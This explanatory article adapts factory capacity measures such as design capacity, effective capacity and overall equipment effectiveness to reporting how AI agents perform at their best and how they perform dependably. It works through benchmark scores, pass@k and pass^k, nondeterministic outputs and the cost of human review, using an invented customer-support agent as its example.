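# Design capacity and effective capacity as a way to report what AI systems can do at best and what they do dependably

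## What design capacity and effective capacity mean in operations management

Design capacity and effective capacity are terms from operations management, the study of how organisations make goods and provide services. They measure how much a system, such as a factory or a call centre, can deliver in a given period. Design capacity is the most it could produce under ideal conditions. Effective capacity is the most it can sustain under normal conditions, after allowing for expected losses. Managers use both figures. If they promised customers the design capacity, they would fall short in most weeks, but they need it to see how much output the expected losses take away.

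People who use artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Developers tend to announce a new AI system with its best scores on standard tests, but a company using the system needs to know how well it will handle ordinary tasks, week after week. The terms "design capacity" and "effective capacity" might help distinguish the two. Whether they do depends first on what they mean in a factory. Textbooks agree on the formulas for these capacities but not on what goes into them.

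### Two capacities, two ratios

In eCampusOntario's *Key Capacity Measures and Performance Indicators*, a chapter of an open Canadian textbook, design capacity is the maximum theoretical output rate of a system. Effective capacity is what remains after subtracting planned downtime, maintenance and "other operational inefficiencies". Actual output is what the system did produce in the period. Dividing actual output by each capacity gives the two standard ratios:

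Utilization = actual output ÷ design capacity

Efficiency = actual output ÷ effective capacity

The second ratio, efficiency, measures how close a factory comes to its own effective capacity, however low that capacity may be. This is narrower than the everyday sense of efficiency, which is wasting little.

The chapter's worked example, which comes from Seneca Polytechnic's *Strategic Capacity Planning*, describes a factory that can make 230 units an hour and runs three eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. That is 168 hours a week, so design capacity is 168 × 230 = 38,640 units a week. Effective capacity is 28,000 units, and last week the factory made 25,000. Utilization is therefore 25,000 ÷ 38,640, or 64.7%, and efficiency is 25,000 ÷ 28,000, or 89.3%.

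The factory produced 13,640 fewer units than its design capacity. Managers had allowed for 10,640 of these before the week began, and the staff fell short of effective capacity by the other 3,000. Someone who saw only the 64.7% utilization figure could wrongly blame the staff for the whole shortfall. Utilization equals efficiency multiplied by the ratio of effective to design capacity (0.893 × 0.725 = 0.647). The efficiency figure has a weakness, because managers can raise it by lowering effective capacity. If they lowered effective capacity to 26,000 units, efficiency would rise to 96.2% with no increase in output, while utilization would stay the same.

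A capacity figure also means little unless we know what the system is producing. McGraw Hill's *Strategic Capacity Management* gives the example of a car plant with 6,000 production hours a year, enough for 150,000 two-door models or 120,000 four-door models. The number of patients a hospital can treat depends on their conditions, so hospitals measure capacity in beds instead. According to Lovejoy's *Note on Capacity Management* (2010), capacity is simplest to measure for a single machine that makes one standard product. Most systems combine people and machines, and how much they can process depends on how they are designed and controlled, so any "inherent" capacity is hard to determine.

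A design capacity can itself be unrealistic. Economists have a related notion of plant capacity, which they have applied mainly to fisheries and hospitals. Critics have long objected that its calculation allows potentially unlimited variable inputs, so the maximum it yields may be one that no real plant could reach. *Plant Capacity and Attainability*, a study in operations research, addresses this problem by putting bounds on those inputs. A design capacity needs similar limits, because "ideal conditions" can mean a well-run shift or an endless supply of extra workers.

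### Where the losses belong

Every textbook distinguishes the gap between design and effective capacity from the gap between effective capacity and actual output, but textbooks differ on which losses belong in each.

One group sorts losses by whether managers planned them. Heyl (2017), in *Capacity and Constraint Management*, a set of slides for a widely used textbook by Heizer, Render and Munson, uses the example of a Frito-Lay crisp factory. Its machines can make 1,000 bags an hour for 16 hours a day, so its design capacity is 16,000 bags a day. The factory loses three hours a day to planned preventive maintenance, employee breaks and setting up machines for different products, which leaves an effective capacity of 13,000. It loses another hour on average to late parts and breakdowns, so actual output is 12,000. Heyl also counts absenteeism and quality problems as unplanned losses.

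Jones and Robinson (2020), in *Operations Management*, make the same distinction. In their example, a machine makes one ball of pizza dough a second, so its design capacity is 3,600 an hour. Six minutes of cleaning in each hour reduces this to an effective capacity of 3,240. A six-minute stop to repair a broken drive belt reduces actual output to 2,880, which is 80% of design capacity (utilization) and 88.9% of effective capacity (efficiency).

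Other sources already subtract losses from quality problems and delays when they calculate effective capacity. eCampusOntario's *Determinants of Effective Capacity* lists substandard quality, which lowers the output rate because staff must inspect and redo the work, among the factors that determine effective capacity, along with absenteeism and late deliveries. These are largely the losses that Heyl subtracts after calculating effective capacity. Accountants also tend to subtract such losses early. *Measuring the Cost of Capacity* (McNair and Vangermeersch, 1996), a guideline for the Institute of Management Accountants, defines "practical capacity" as theoretical capacity less unavoidable nonproductive time, such as breakdowns, set-ups and maintenance.

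CIPS, the professional body for procurement, deducts the most losses. Its *Capacity Management* (2020) defines effective capacity as what remains after both avoidable and unavoidable losses. That seems to leave nothing to separate effective capacity from actual output, yet the paper's example has a work centre with a design capacity of 200 units a day, an effective capacity of 180 and an output of 160. The paper also uses "efficiency" for two different ratios, effective capacity to design capacity (90% here) and actual output to effective capacity (88.9%).

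A third usage separates the two capacities by how long a rate can be kept up, rather than by types of loss. In an exercise in O'Reilly's *Operations Management*, Beth's Bakery can comfortably make 60 brownies a day, or 100 if Beth brings in her two aunts and works overtime. Design capacity is the short-lived peak of 100, and effective capacity is the 60 she can keep up. Efficiency can then exceed 100%, as it does in several of the exercises. Joe's Tasty Burger has a design capacity of 400 hamburgers a day and an effective capacity of 250, but has lately been making 300. Its efficiency is 300/250, or 120%, a sign that Joe is running the kitchen harder than he can keep up for long.

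McGraw Hill notes that a figure of 480 cars a day could be a one-day peak or a six-month average, and the number alone doesn't show which. To address this, the book uses the "best operating level", the volume at which the average cost of a unit is lowest. A plant with a best operating level of 500 cars that makes 480 has a utilization rate of 96%. This ratio differs from the utilization defined above, despite the similar name. For services, the best operating level is near 70% of maximum capacity because customers arrive irregularly and queues build up. Emergency rooms should aim for low utilization because delays there can be fatal.

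The Frito-Lay factory loses an average of one hour a day to late parts and breakdowns. This loss is unplanned, but it is about the same every day, so a manager with a month of records could predict it. The second row below shows how much the choice matters by moving that hour into the first gap.

| Case | Design capacity per day | Effective capacity per day | Actual output per day | Utilization | Efficiency |
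|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frito-Lay, only planned losses in the first gap | 16,000 | 13,000 | 12,000 | 75% | 92.3% |
| Frito-Lay, all expected losses in the first gap | 16,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 75% | 100% |
| Joe's Tasty Burger, peak against sustainable rate | 400 | 250 | 300 | 75% | 120% |

Utilization is the same in every row, but efficiency runs from 92.3% to 120%. The two Frito-Lay rows describe the same factory and differ only in the definition of effective capacity. Comparing two efficiency figures therefore requires knowing how each author defined effective capacity.

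From here on, effective capacity means the most a system can sustain after all the losses that experience gives reason to expect, planned or not. Work that fails to meet the required standard counts as a loss. The second gap includes only unexpected losses and any shortage of orders. Frito-Lay's daily hour of breakdowns therefore belongs in the first gap, while time lost to a drive belt that snaps once in three years belongs in the second.

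The first reason for this convention is that people need to be able to rely on the lower figure, and a buyer who needs 13,000 bags a day from Frito-Lay will get fewer nearly every day. The second is that an AI system that gets one task in five wrong does so while running normally, with no maintenance under way. If quality problems were counted in the second gap, the system's effective capacity would be almost as high as its design capacity, and the two figures would hide the difference they are meant to show.

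A drawback of this convention is that once managers treat an hour of breakdowns as normal, they may stop trying to eliminate it. Partly for this reason, McNair and Vangermeersch recommend theoretical capacity as the baseline for internal reports, and they class the choice of any lower baseline as a source of waste. This is a good reason to always print the design figure next to the effective one.

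### Overall equipment effectiveness

Factories have another measure that treats quality as a loss like any other. Seiichi Nakajima introduced overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) in his 1982 book *TPM Tenkai* as a central part of total productive maintenance, a method for reducing equipment losses that involves the people who run the machines as well as those who repair them. OEE is the share of scheduled time that yields good output at full speed, and it is the product of three factors:

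OEE = availability × performance × quality

Availability is the share of scheduled time in which the machine runs. Performance is its speed while running, as a share of its maximum speed. Quality is the share of units that meet the specification without rework.

A machine with an availability of 0.90, a performance of 0.95 and a quality of 0.99 has an OEE of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.846. Over a 480-minute shift, it runs for 432 minutes. Because it runs slightly slow, it produces what it would make in about 410 minutes at full speed. Removing the defects leaves about 406 minutes' worth of good units. Each of the three losses is 10% or less, but together they amount to more than 15% of the shift.

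OEE equals utilization if design capacity covers only the scheduled hours and actual output counts only good units. Managers can also use past OEE to estimate effective capacity. If this machine could make 10,000 units a week in its scheduled hours and its OEE has stayed around 0.846 for months, they can plan on roughly 8,460 good units in an average week.

Two shifts can have the same OEE but very different defect rates. Suppose the early shift has an availability of 75%, a performance of 85% and a quality of 95%, while the late shift has 85%, 95% and 75%. Both have an OEE of 60.6%, but 25% of the late shift's output is defective, compared with 5% of the early shift's. This difference matters where defects are expensive or dangerous, so a manager needs to see the factors separately.

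The maximum speed is also hard to establish, because manufacturers' data sheets often do not give the true limit. Some plants estimate it by adding 20% to the fastest rate they have ever recorded, and treat the result as 100%.

### What managers do with each gap

Managers narrow the gap between design and effective capacity mostly through investment and changes to the design of the work, such as shortening set-ups, adding a shift or redesigning a step that regularly produces defects. According to McNair and Vangermeersch, measuring against theoretical capacity makes unneeded plant expansions less likely because it reveals potential the company already has. The gap between effective capacity and actual output calls for quicker responses, such as finding out what broke this week. CIPS puts the boundary between short-term and long-term capacity management at about six months. Agency staff and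 overtime are short-term measures, while new equipment or a new site is a long-term one.

Managers also use capacity figures in forecasts. Heyl gives the example of a bakery whose production line has a design capacity of 201,600 rolls a week, an effective capacity of 175,000, and an actual output of 148,000. The managers want to add an identical line but expect it to make only 130,000 rolls a week. The two lines together would make 278,000 rolls, 18,000 fewer than a forecast that simply doubled the first line's output. Utilization would fall from 73.4% to 68.95%, and efficiency from 84.6% to 79.43%.

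A product's calculated cost also depends on which measure of capacity is used. In CAUL's *Cost Accounting and Production Capacity*, an Australian open textbook, Lehigh Steel spends 0.06 minutes of finishing time on a product called a condition round. That time costs 4.32 cents if the accountants spread the cost of the finishing machines over normal capacity, the average level of use, and 2.52 cents if they spread it over practical capacity. Under the first method, a drop in orders for one product makes the others look more expensive, even though their production hasn't changed.

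### A few terms from AI

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. The same model can score quite differently in two scaffolds, much as the same machine can produce different amounts in two factories.

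The output of most AI systems is also stochastic, meaning it can differ between runs on the same input. A language model produces text piece by piece, and at each step the software usually draws the next piece at random from candidates the model has weighted by probability. One different word early on can change the rest of the answer, or the rest of an agent's actions. The pizza-dough machine produces a nearly identical 400-gram ball every second, but an agent given the same request twice may book the right flight the first time and the wrong one the second.

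## Applying the two capacities to an AI system

Like a machine that makes pizza dough, an AI agent that answers customers' questions has a top speed, loses some time to breakdowns and produces some work that nobody can use, so the factory terms carry over to AI fairly easily. The harder part is deciding what counts as ideal conditions, what counts as a good unit, and who finds the bad ones.

### Matching the terms

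Developers can create ideal conditions for an AI model by tuning the prompt, the written instructions the model receives, to suit the test. They can also let the model try each task many times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, as the pass@k measure does. Or they can give the model a large computing budget so that it works longer on each answer. Each of these methods can raise the score, and the resulting score could be reported as the model's design capacity.

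Some methods of raising an AI system's score are closer to normal use than others. A company can copy a tuned prompt for almost nothing, and it can buy more computing if the results are worth the price. Counting only the best of many attempts is further from normal use, because a customer receives one answer and someone has to know which attempt was right. Such a score resembles the plant capacities that critics reject for assuming unlimited inputs.

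*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to calculate what ideal conditions cost. It treats a language model as a "stochastic producer" whose unit of output is a correct solution, and divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. At $0.06 an attempt and a 30% chance of success, a correct solution costs $0.20 on average. In tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, two common ways of spending more computing on an answer, majority voting and self-refinement, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the cost. Models and prices have changed a great deal since then, but a design capacity figure still means little without the computing budget used to reach it.

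Effective capacity corresponds to the acceptable results a system can sustain under stated operating conditions (tasks, inputs, tools, load and supervision). Some definitions of AI "capability" come close to this. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, defines a model's capabilities as what it can reliably do "given specified inputs and conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Under either definition, a system that solved a task once in fifty attempts would not have the capability.

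The philosophical account also separates competence from performance, so a system can fail at a task and still be competent at it. That distinction helps a researcher who wants to know what a model might do with better instructions, but not a buyer, who can only use what the system delivers. Effective capacity therefore has to measure performance, with the buyer's own business conditions as the specified conditions.

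### Matching the losses

In a factory, quality problems, delays and the handling of materials all reduce effective capacity. Each has a counterpart in AI.

A quality problem is an answer that falls short of the acceptance standard, the quality at which people can use work without redoing it. This standard is harder to specify than the weight of a dough ball. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents, contrasts ordinary benchmarks, which use a single measure fixed in advance, with real work, which experts judge by many criteria. Acceptance also comes in degrees. Fateh and Liu (2026), in *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents*, describe a Google Cloud team whose agent drafts corrections to technical documentation. The team recorded whether people accepted each correction unchanged, accepted it with edits or reverted it. A company has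 to decide whether edited work meets the standard before it can count quality problems.

Delays include slow responses, queues, outages and retries. Engineers who run language models often measure "goodput", which the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the number of requests per second that a system completes within set time limits. According to *Revisiting Service Level Objectives and System Level Metrics* (2024), software that maximizes goodput tends to abandon requests that are already late, because completing them adds nothing to goodput, and users mind that more than a slow reply.

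The boundary between delay and poor quality also depends on the scoring rule. In *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of language models, any answer that takes more than five minutes counts as a failure. One model, Kimi K2.6, scored 60% and ran out of time on 8% of its tasks, so about a fifth of its failures were late answers. A calculation with separate factors for speed and quality must count each late answer under only one of them, or it will subtract the same loss twice.

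Handling losses occur in a factory when materials move between steps. An AI agent can have similar losses when it moves information, as it picks a tool, fills in the inputs, reads the result and passes the work to another agent or a person. *JAUNT* (2025), a method for choosing tools for language models, includes separate probabilities that a request reaches the right tool, that the tool works and that the network stays up. If each probability were 97% and the failures were independent, about 9% of requests would fail at one of these points, however well the model wrote.

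Hand-offs to people can go wrong too. At Google Cloud, checking went quickly when a technical writer was responsible for handling a documentation error and the agent assisted. When the agent was fully responsible, people were unsure who should check its work, and Fateh and Liu report that the whole process took longer despite the automation.

Some handling losses do not show up in the final score. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) covers six agents that made quality and maintenance decisions for a manufacturing process, and catalogues failures that a correctness score misses. Other manufacturing studies have reported similar silent tool failures. *The Missing Triad* (2026), an article by Haluk Demirkan in the magazine of the operations-research society INFORMS, recommends treating a correct answer from the wrong tool call as a "latent incident".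 This is sensible because the same call could easily produce a wrong answer next time.

| In a factory | In an AI system | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Design capacity | Results with tuned prompts, many attempts or a high computing budget | Best score and top speed, with the conditions for each |
| Effective capacity | Acceptable results the system can sustain under stated operating conditions | Average acceptable results per day over several weeks |
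| Actual output | Acceptable results the system delivered in the period | Acceptable results on the day in question |
| Quality problems | Answers below the acceptance standard | Shares that people accept, edit and reject |
| Delays | Slow responses, queues, outages and retries | Time in service, and share of requests finished within the time limit |
| Handling losses | Failed tool calls, missing context, confused hand-offs and reformatting | Wrong tools, invented inputs and cases a person had to take over |

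### An invented support agent

Customer support is a convenient example because the work arrives as separate requests. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a chatbot takes each request first and staff take the ones it can't resolve. The figures in this example are invented.

A vendor rates a support agent at 1,000 requests a day. The agent is available 98% of the time. While running, it works at 90% of its rated speed because it has to repeat failed tool calls. The company that uses it would accept 80% of its answers.

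Requests processed = 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 882

Acceptable answers = 882 × 0.80 ≈ 706

Unacceptable answers = 882 − 706 = 176

Multiplying the three factors gives an OEE of 70.6%. If the factors are long-run averages, the agent's effective capacity is about 706 acceptable answers a day, which is 294 below its rating. Downtime accounts for 20 answers of that shortfall, slow running for 98 and poor quality for 176.

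Suppose an unusual fault on Tuesday cuts the day's output to 650 acceptable answers. Utilization is 650/1,000, or 65%, and efficiency is 650/706, or 92%. The manager should ask the vendor about the fault, but fixing it would recover only 56 answers. Gaining some of the 294 answers between effective and design capacity would require changing the system, such as by giving the agent better access to customers' orders.

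This calculation has no separate factor for handling losses. A failed tool call lowers the speed if the agent retries it successfully, and lowers the acceptance rate if the agent continues without the information and gives a wrong answer. The company needs a separate record of what caused each loss to tell which repairs would help.

### Rates and proportions

The vendor's rating of 1,000 requests a day is a rate, whereas a benchmark score is a proportion and doesn't show how many tasks a system can complete in a day. If the support agent scored 92% on a benchmark of customer requests, that figure could be used only to estimate the acceptance rate, not availability or speed.

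Textbook factory examples usually assume that a machine makes no defective units under ideal conditions, but an AI model can make mistakes even then. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 92% of them right under ideal conditions would produce 920 acceptable answers, which is the figure to compare with 706. The accuracy and speed should come from the same test, because a high computing budget often raises accuracy but slows the answers down. Multiplying the best accuracy by the top speed may therefore give an output that the system can't achieve.

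Robotics researchers already report rates of work. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a model that controls robots, measures how many tasks a robot completes per hour in a continuous run and the average time between interventions by people. A robot that completed 60 tasks in an hour and needed help three times would average 20 minutes between interventions. These figures are much closer to a factory's capacity than a success rate is, but they apply only to the tasks in the test.

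### The mix of tasks

McGraw Hill's car plant has one capacity for two-door models and another for four-door models, and its managers choose which to build. A support agent has to take the requests that arrive. Suppose that 60% of requests are routine and 40% are difficult, and that 95% of the agent's answers to routine requests are acceptable, compared with 57.5% for difficult ones. Overall acceptance is then 80%, as in the example. If a price rise brings in more complaints and difficult requests rise to 60% of the total, acceptance falls to 72.5%, and the same agent produces about 639 acceptable answers a day instead of 706.

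A company can also change the mix deliberately. If it sends more of the difficult requests straight to staff, the agent's acceptance rate rises, although the agent is no better at any kind of request. Two companies that use the same agent could therefore correctly report quite different effective capacities.

Benchmarks also mix tasks, in proportions that may not match those of any business. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a catalogue of measures for companies that use AI, cites a large study by Roig (2025) in which a model's rank on public leaderboards poorly predicted its performance on routine business tasks. Small changes to prompts and tool messages also altered accuracy and cost by large factors. INFORMS adds that aggregate accuracy figures assume the units are independent and stationary, two assumptions that agents working in several steps routinely violate. Such figures can also hide a rare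 catastrophe because they count every failure equally. In the support example, an agent that wrongly refunded every order in the database would have added only one to the 176 unacceptable answers.

Reporting a separate figure for each type of task, as the car plant does for each model, would answer much of this objection. The figures would still not reflect the severity of the catastrophe, because a count gives every bad answer the same weight.

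### The cost of finding the bad answers

A factory can often remove defective units cheaply, using a gauge or a camera to reject them before shipping. But the support agent's 176 bad answers are unmarked and look much like the 706 good ones, and agents can't be relied on to point them out. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes tests of 14 models in which the agents were weakest at recognizing their own errors. On one benchmark, most models were no better than chance at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Newer models may do better, but a company would need to test this before relying on an agent's stated confidence.

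If a person takes three minutes to check an answer, checking all 882 answers from one day of the agent's work takes 44 hours, or five and a half eight-hour working days. Measuring effective capacity takes much less time, because a company can estimate its acceptance rate from a sample. Checking a random sample of 100 answers takes five hours and gives the rate to within about eight percentage points. However, the sample would contain only about 20 of the 176 bad answers, and the rest would still reach customers.

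Whether checking every answer is worthwhile depends on how long the work would take without the agent. Suppose checkers catch every bad answer and rewriting one takes as long as answering from scratch. The agent then saves time only if an answer from scratch takes more than 3.75 minutes. At six minutes an answer, staff would need about 88 hours to handle the 882 requests alone, and about 62 hours to check the agent's answers and rewrite the bad ones. That saves about 26 hours, far less than one would expect from a rating of 1,000 requests a day.

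Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out the same comparison for a team whose tasks wait in a queue. In their mathematical model, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review and expected rework take less human attention than doing the tasks by hand, and only if the team sends enough of its tasks through the AI. They also drop the assumption that review catches every error. The chance of missing an error falls quickly with the first minutes of review and then levels off, because review alone cannot find some errors. If 2% of the support agent's answers contain errors that review cannot find, and each minute of checking halves the rest of the error rate, one minute per answer would reduce the error rate from 20% to 11%, and three minutes would reduce it to 4.25%. Three minutes per answer would add up to 44 hours of checking a day, and about 37 bad answers a day would still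 get through.

Their model also implies that as the queue grows, it becomes rational for reviewers to check fewer answers, and to check them less carefully, because each minute of review delays more waiting tasks. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates software teams and finds that, at the highest level of AI use, a team with weak engineering practices lost its gain in output because review had reached its limit. Neither result comes from measurements of a real workplace, but both follow from the fact that reviewers also have a limited capacity.

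OEE doesn't show this problem, just as it didn't show the difference in defects between the two factory shifts. A second support agent with an availability of 80%, a speed of 90% and an acceptance rate of 98% would have the same OEE as the first, but it would process only 720 requests a day and give only 14 bad answers. The other 280 requests would go to staff, who would know they had to handle them. Most companies would prefer this agent because it is easier to plan for unprocessed requests than to find mistakes in answers that look finished.

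### Where checking is cheap

The objection about inspection is much weaker for work that a computer can check. A programmer can run a set of tests on an agent's code in seconds, and the agent can use the results to correct its mistakes before anyone sees them. A bad unit of such work may require only another attempt, which makes the AI system more like a factory where a camera inspects units at the end of the line.

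*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) distinguishes three questions about code: whether it works as intended, whether it is fast and secure enough, and whether people can change it safely later. Code can pass every functional test and still be hard to maintain, so the article describes additional automatic checks for maintainability.

A failed test also doesn't show where the mistake is. Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, describe automated verification as inexpensive but imperfect evidence. When an agent's code fails, the cause may be the requirements, the code or other software it depends on. Repeating only the last step may preserve the mistake, while starting again discards good work. In a simulation built on 177 real software defects, also asking experts for a diagnosis in selected cases raised the share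 of tasks finished on time by an average of 3.27 percentage points compared with automated recovery alone.

Customer support also allows some simple checks. A program can block a refund larger than the original payment, or a price outside the permitted range, regardless of the agent's output. INFORMS calls these "invariant checks". They prevent some of the most expensive errors, but they can't determine whether a polite reply about a delivery answers the customer's question.

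In other cases, checking adds little work because a person would read the output anyway. Rabanser and colleagues say that tools such as coding assistants get a reliability "discount" for this reason. The discount is greatest where the reader can spot a mistake immediately. For example, someone who sees a bad suggestion for the next word in an email loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

### Existing measures that resemble OEE

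Researchers have already built measures like OEE for the hardware that AI runs on. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, introduce one for the thousands of specialised chips on which Google trains and runs its models:

ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's total chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which a job makes progress and saves it, so work lost in a crash doesn't count, much as a factory doesn't count scrap. Program goodput is the ideal running time divided by the actual running time. Like OEE, the product of the three shows managers which kind of loss to tackle. It measures only how well the chips are used, so a fleet could score 100% even if its models got every question wrong.

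*GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (Smolaks, 2025) reports that servers training models on GPUs, the chips most widely used for AI, are operational 80% of the time on average. While running, even well-optimized models reach only 35% to 45% of the chips' computing performance. Together, these figures imply that training delivers about 28% to 36% of what the hardware could do in theory.

Other measures focus on the quality and cost of the work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities to an agent's individual actions. The invented support agent would have 200,000 defects per million whole answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) proposes the CLEAR framework, which scores agents on cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability, and calculates the cost per successful task. *EnterpriseVal* reports that experts' judgements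 of whether an agent would succeed in production agreed far better with this kind of score than with accuracy alone.

Where writers on AI do use the word "capacity", they often mean the capacity of the people around the system. Augment Code, which sells software for running coding agents, proposes in its guide to *software factory metrics* that companies track "agent fleet capacity" by comparing the amount of generated work with the time available to review it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) introduces OpAUC, a score for algorithms that predict who needs help, such as which patients to call. The score accounts for how many people the service can treat, since a better ranking of patients is of little use if nobody has time to see them. The term OEE also appears in work on AI, but *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) uses it to rate mining equipment rather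 than the AI agent that calculates it.

None of these measures rates an AI system's answers by multiplying availability, speed and acceptance, and a literature search found no other measure that does. The table of matching terms and the support-agent calculation are therefore this reference's own proposal, and there is not yet evidence from any company's records that they would help managers make better decisions.

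## How random output changes the meaning of capacity

The support-agent calculation deducted the 20% of unacceptable answers as a fixed loss, like the six minutes of every hour that the pizza-dough machine loses to cleaning. A manager knows which six minutes those will be, but an acceptance rate doesn't show which answers will be bad or whether a second attempt at the same request would go any better. Two AI systems with the same acceptance rate can differ on both points, and a company needs to know both before it can plan around the bad answers.

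### Why the same input gives different outputs

Most of the variation comes from sampling, the random draw the software uses to pick the next piece of text. The "temperature" setting controls how often it draws less likely candidates. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely one, so the same question should always get the same answer.

Even when a model always picks the most probable next token, its output often varies between runs of the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the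 size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Changes in server load therefore change the batch size and, very slightly, the probabilities, which occasionally makes a different token the most probable.

Thinking Machines ran the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (the pieces in which a model writes text). Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, making the output repeatable increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

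Other people's requests to an AI server can change the answer a user gets, whereas a rush of orders at a factory can delay a customer's delivery but rarely changes the product.

Removing the randomness would not make the answers correct, because a server that always gave the same answer to the same request would also repeat its mistakes. Agents also face variation from outside the model, because a customer may reply differently the second time, or a database may have changed since the last run.

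### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Pass@k comes from research on programs that write code. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated informal descriptions of programs into code and used test cases to find a translation that worked. Trying up to 100 translations of each program raised their success rate from 25.6% to 44.7%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credit Kulal's team with the measure and give the usual way to estimate it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, because a company needs such an agent to succeed every time.

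If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If c of the n runs succeeded, C(n − c, k) is the number of choices that contain only failures, and C(c, k) is the number that contain only successes. For example, if seven of ten runs succeeded, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures and 21 contain only successes. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 3/45, or 93.3%, and pass^2 is 21/45, or 46.7%. A benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

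A shortcut is to calculate both measures directly from the 70% success rate, which gives 1 − 0.3² = 91% for pass@2 and 0.7² = 49% for pass^2. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased for pass@k. On average it makes pass@k too low, and by the same reasoning it makes pass^k too high. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) accepts the bias and uses the shortcut for pass^k because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to compare systems on difficult tasks.

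Both estimates also assume that the runs are interchangeable. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this holds only if earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged. That is easier to ensure in a benchmark, which can restore its database before each run, than in a company whose agent has already refunded the wrong customer.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k, a score that could serve as a design capacity, as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose among k samples. In their experiments, one version of Codex, an early code-writing model, solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt and 77.5% when the oracle could choose among 100 attempts. When the researchers instead submitted the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so only about a sixth of the gain remained without the tests.

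The best settings for peak performance may also differ from the best settings for ordinary performance. For one of the smaller models tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed. A vendor that reports pass@100 at one temperature and sells the system at another is reporting results for a different configuration from the one it sells.

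### Two systems that both average 70%

Suppose System A has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task, independent of earlier attempts. System B always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest. A benchmark that runs each task once would score both at about 70%.

Over five runs, System A succeeds at least once on 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% of tasks, and succeeds every time on 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of them. For System B, both figures are 70%.

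| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 99.8% | 70% |
| Success in all five runs (pass^5) | 16.8% | 70% |
| Tasks on which two runs give different results | 42% | 0% |
| Tasks on which most of five runs succeed | 83.7% | 70% |

The textbook method of subtracting an expected loss from a peak can't distinguish these systems, because each loses 30 out of 100 requests. Using pass@5 as the peak is worse. It gives System A a gap of almost 30 points between its peak and its average but gives System B no gap. System B then appears to have no losses, even though it fails on nearly a third of its tasks.

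The average is enough when every request is new and gets a single attempt. Out of 882 requests a day, both systems will answer about 617 acceptably, so a company that only counts acceptable answers has no reason to prefer either system. This is a fair defence of the support-agent calculation in the previous section, but it depends on a stable mix of requests. If the kinds of request that System B can't handle grow from 30% to 40% of the total, its acceptance rate falls to 60%, while System A's stays at 70%.

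The systems also need different remedies. A company can learn which tasks System B fails and send those to staff, after which System B is completely dependable on the rest. No such list is possible for System A, because any request might fail. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, likewise notes that mitigation can be targeted when failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, but not when they are unpredictable. It draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which scores consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. System A scores 0.16 and System B scores 1. A system that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score should be reported with an accuracy figure.

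Making a server fully repeatable would turn System A into something like System B. Each exact request would always succeed or always fail, and the average success rate would stay near 70%. This could help testers by letting them reproduce every failure. It would do little for a customer whose request always fails. Repeating the request wouldn't help, though rewording it might.

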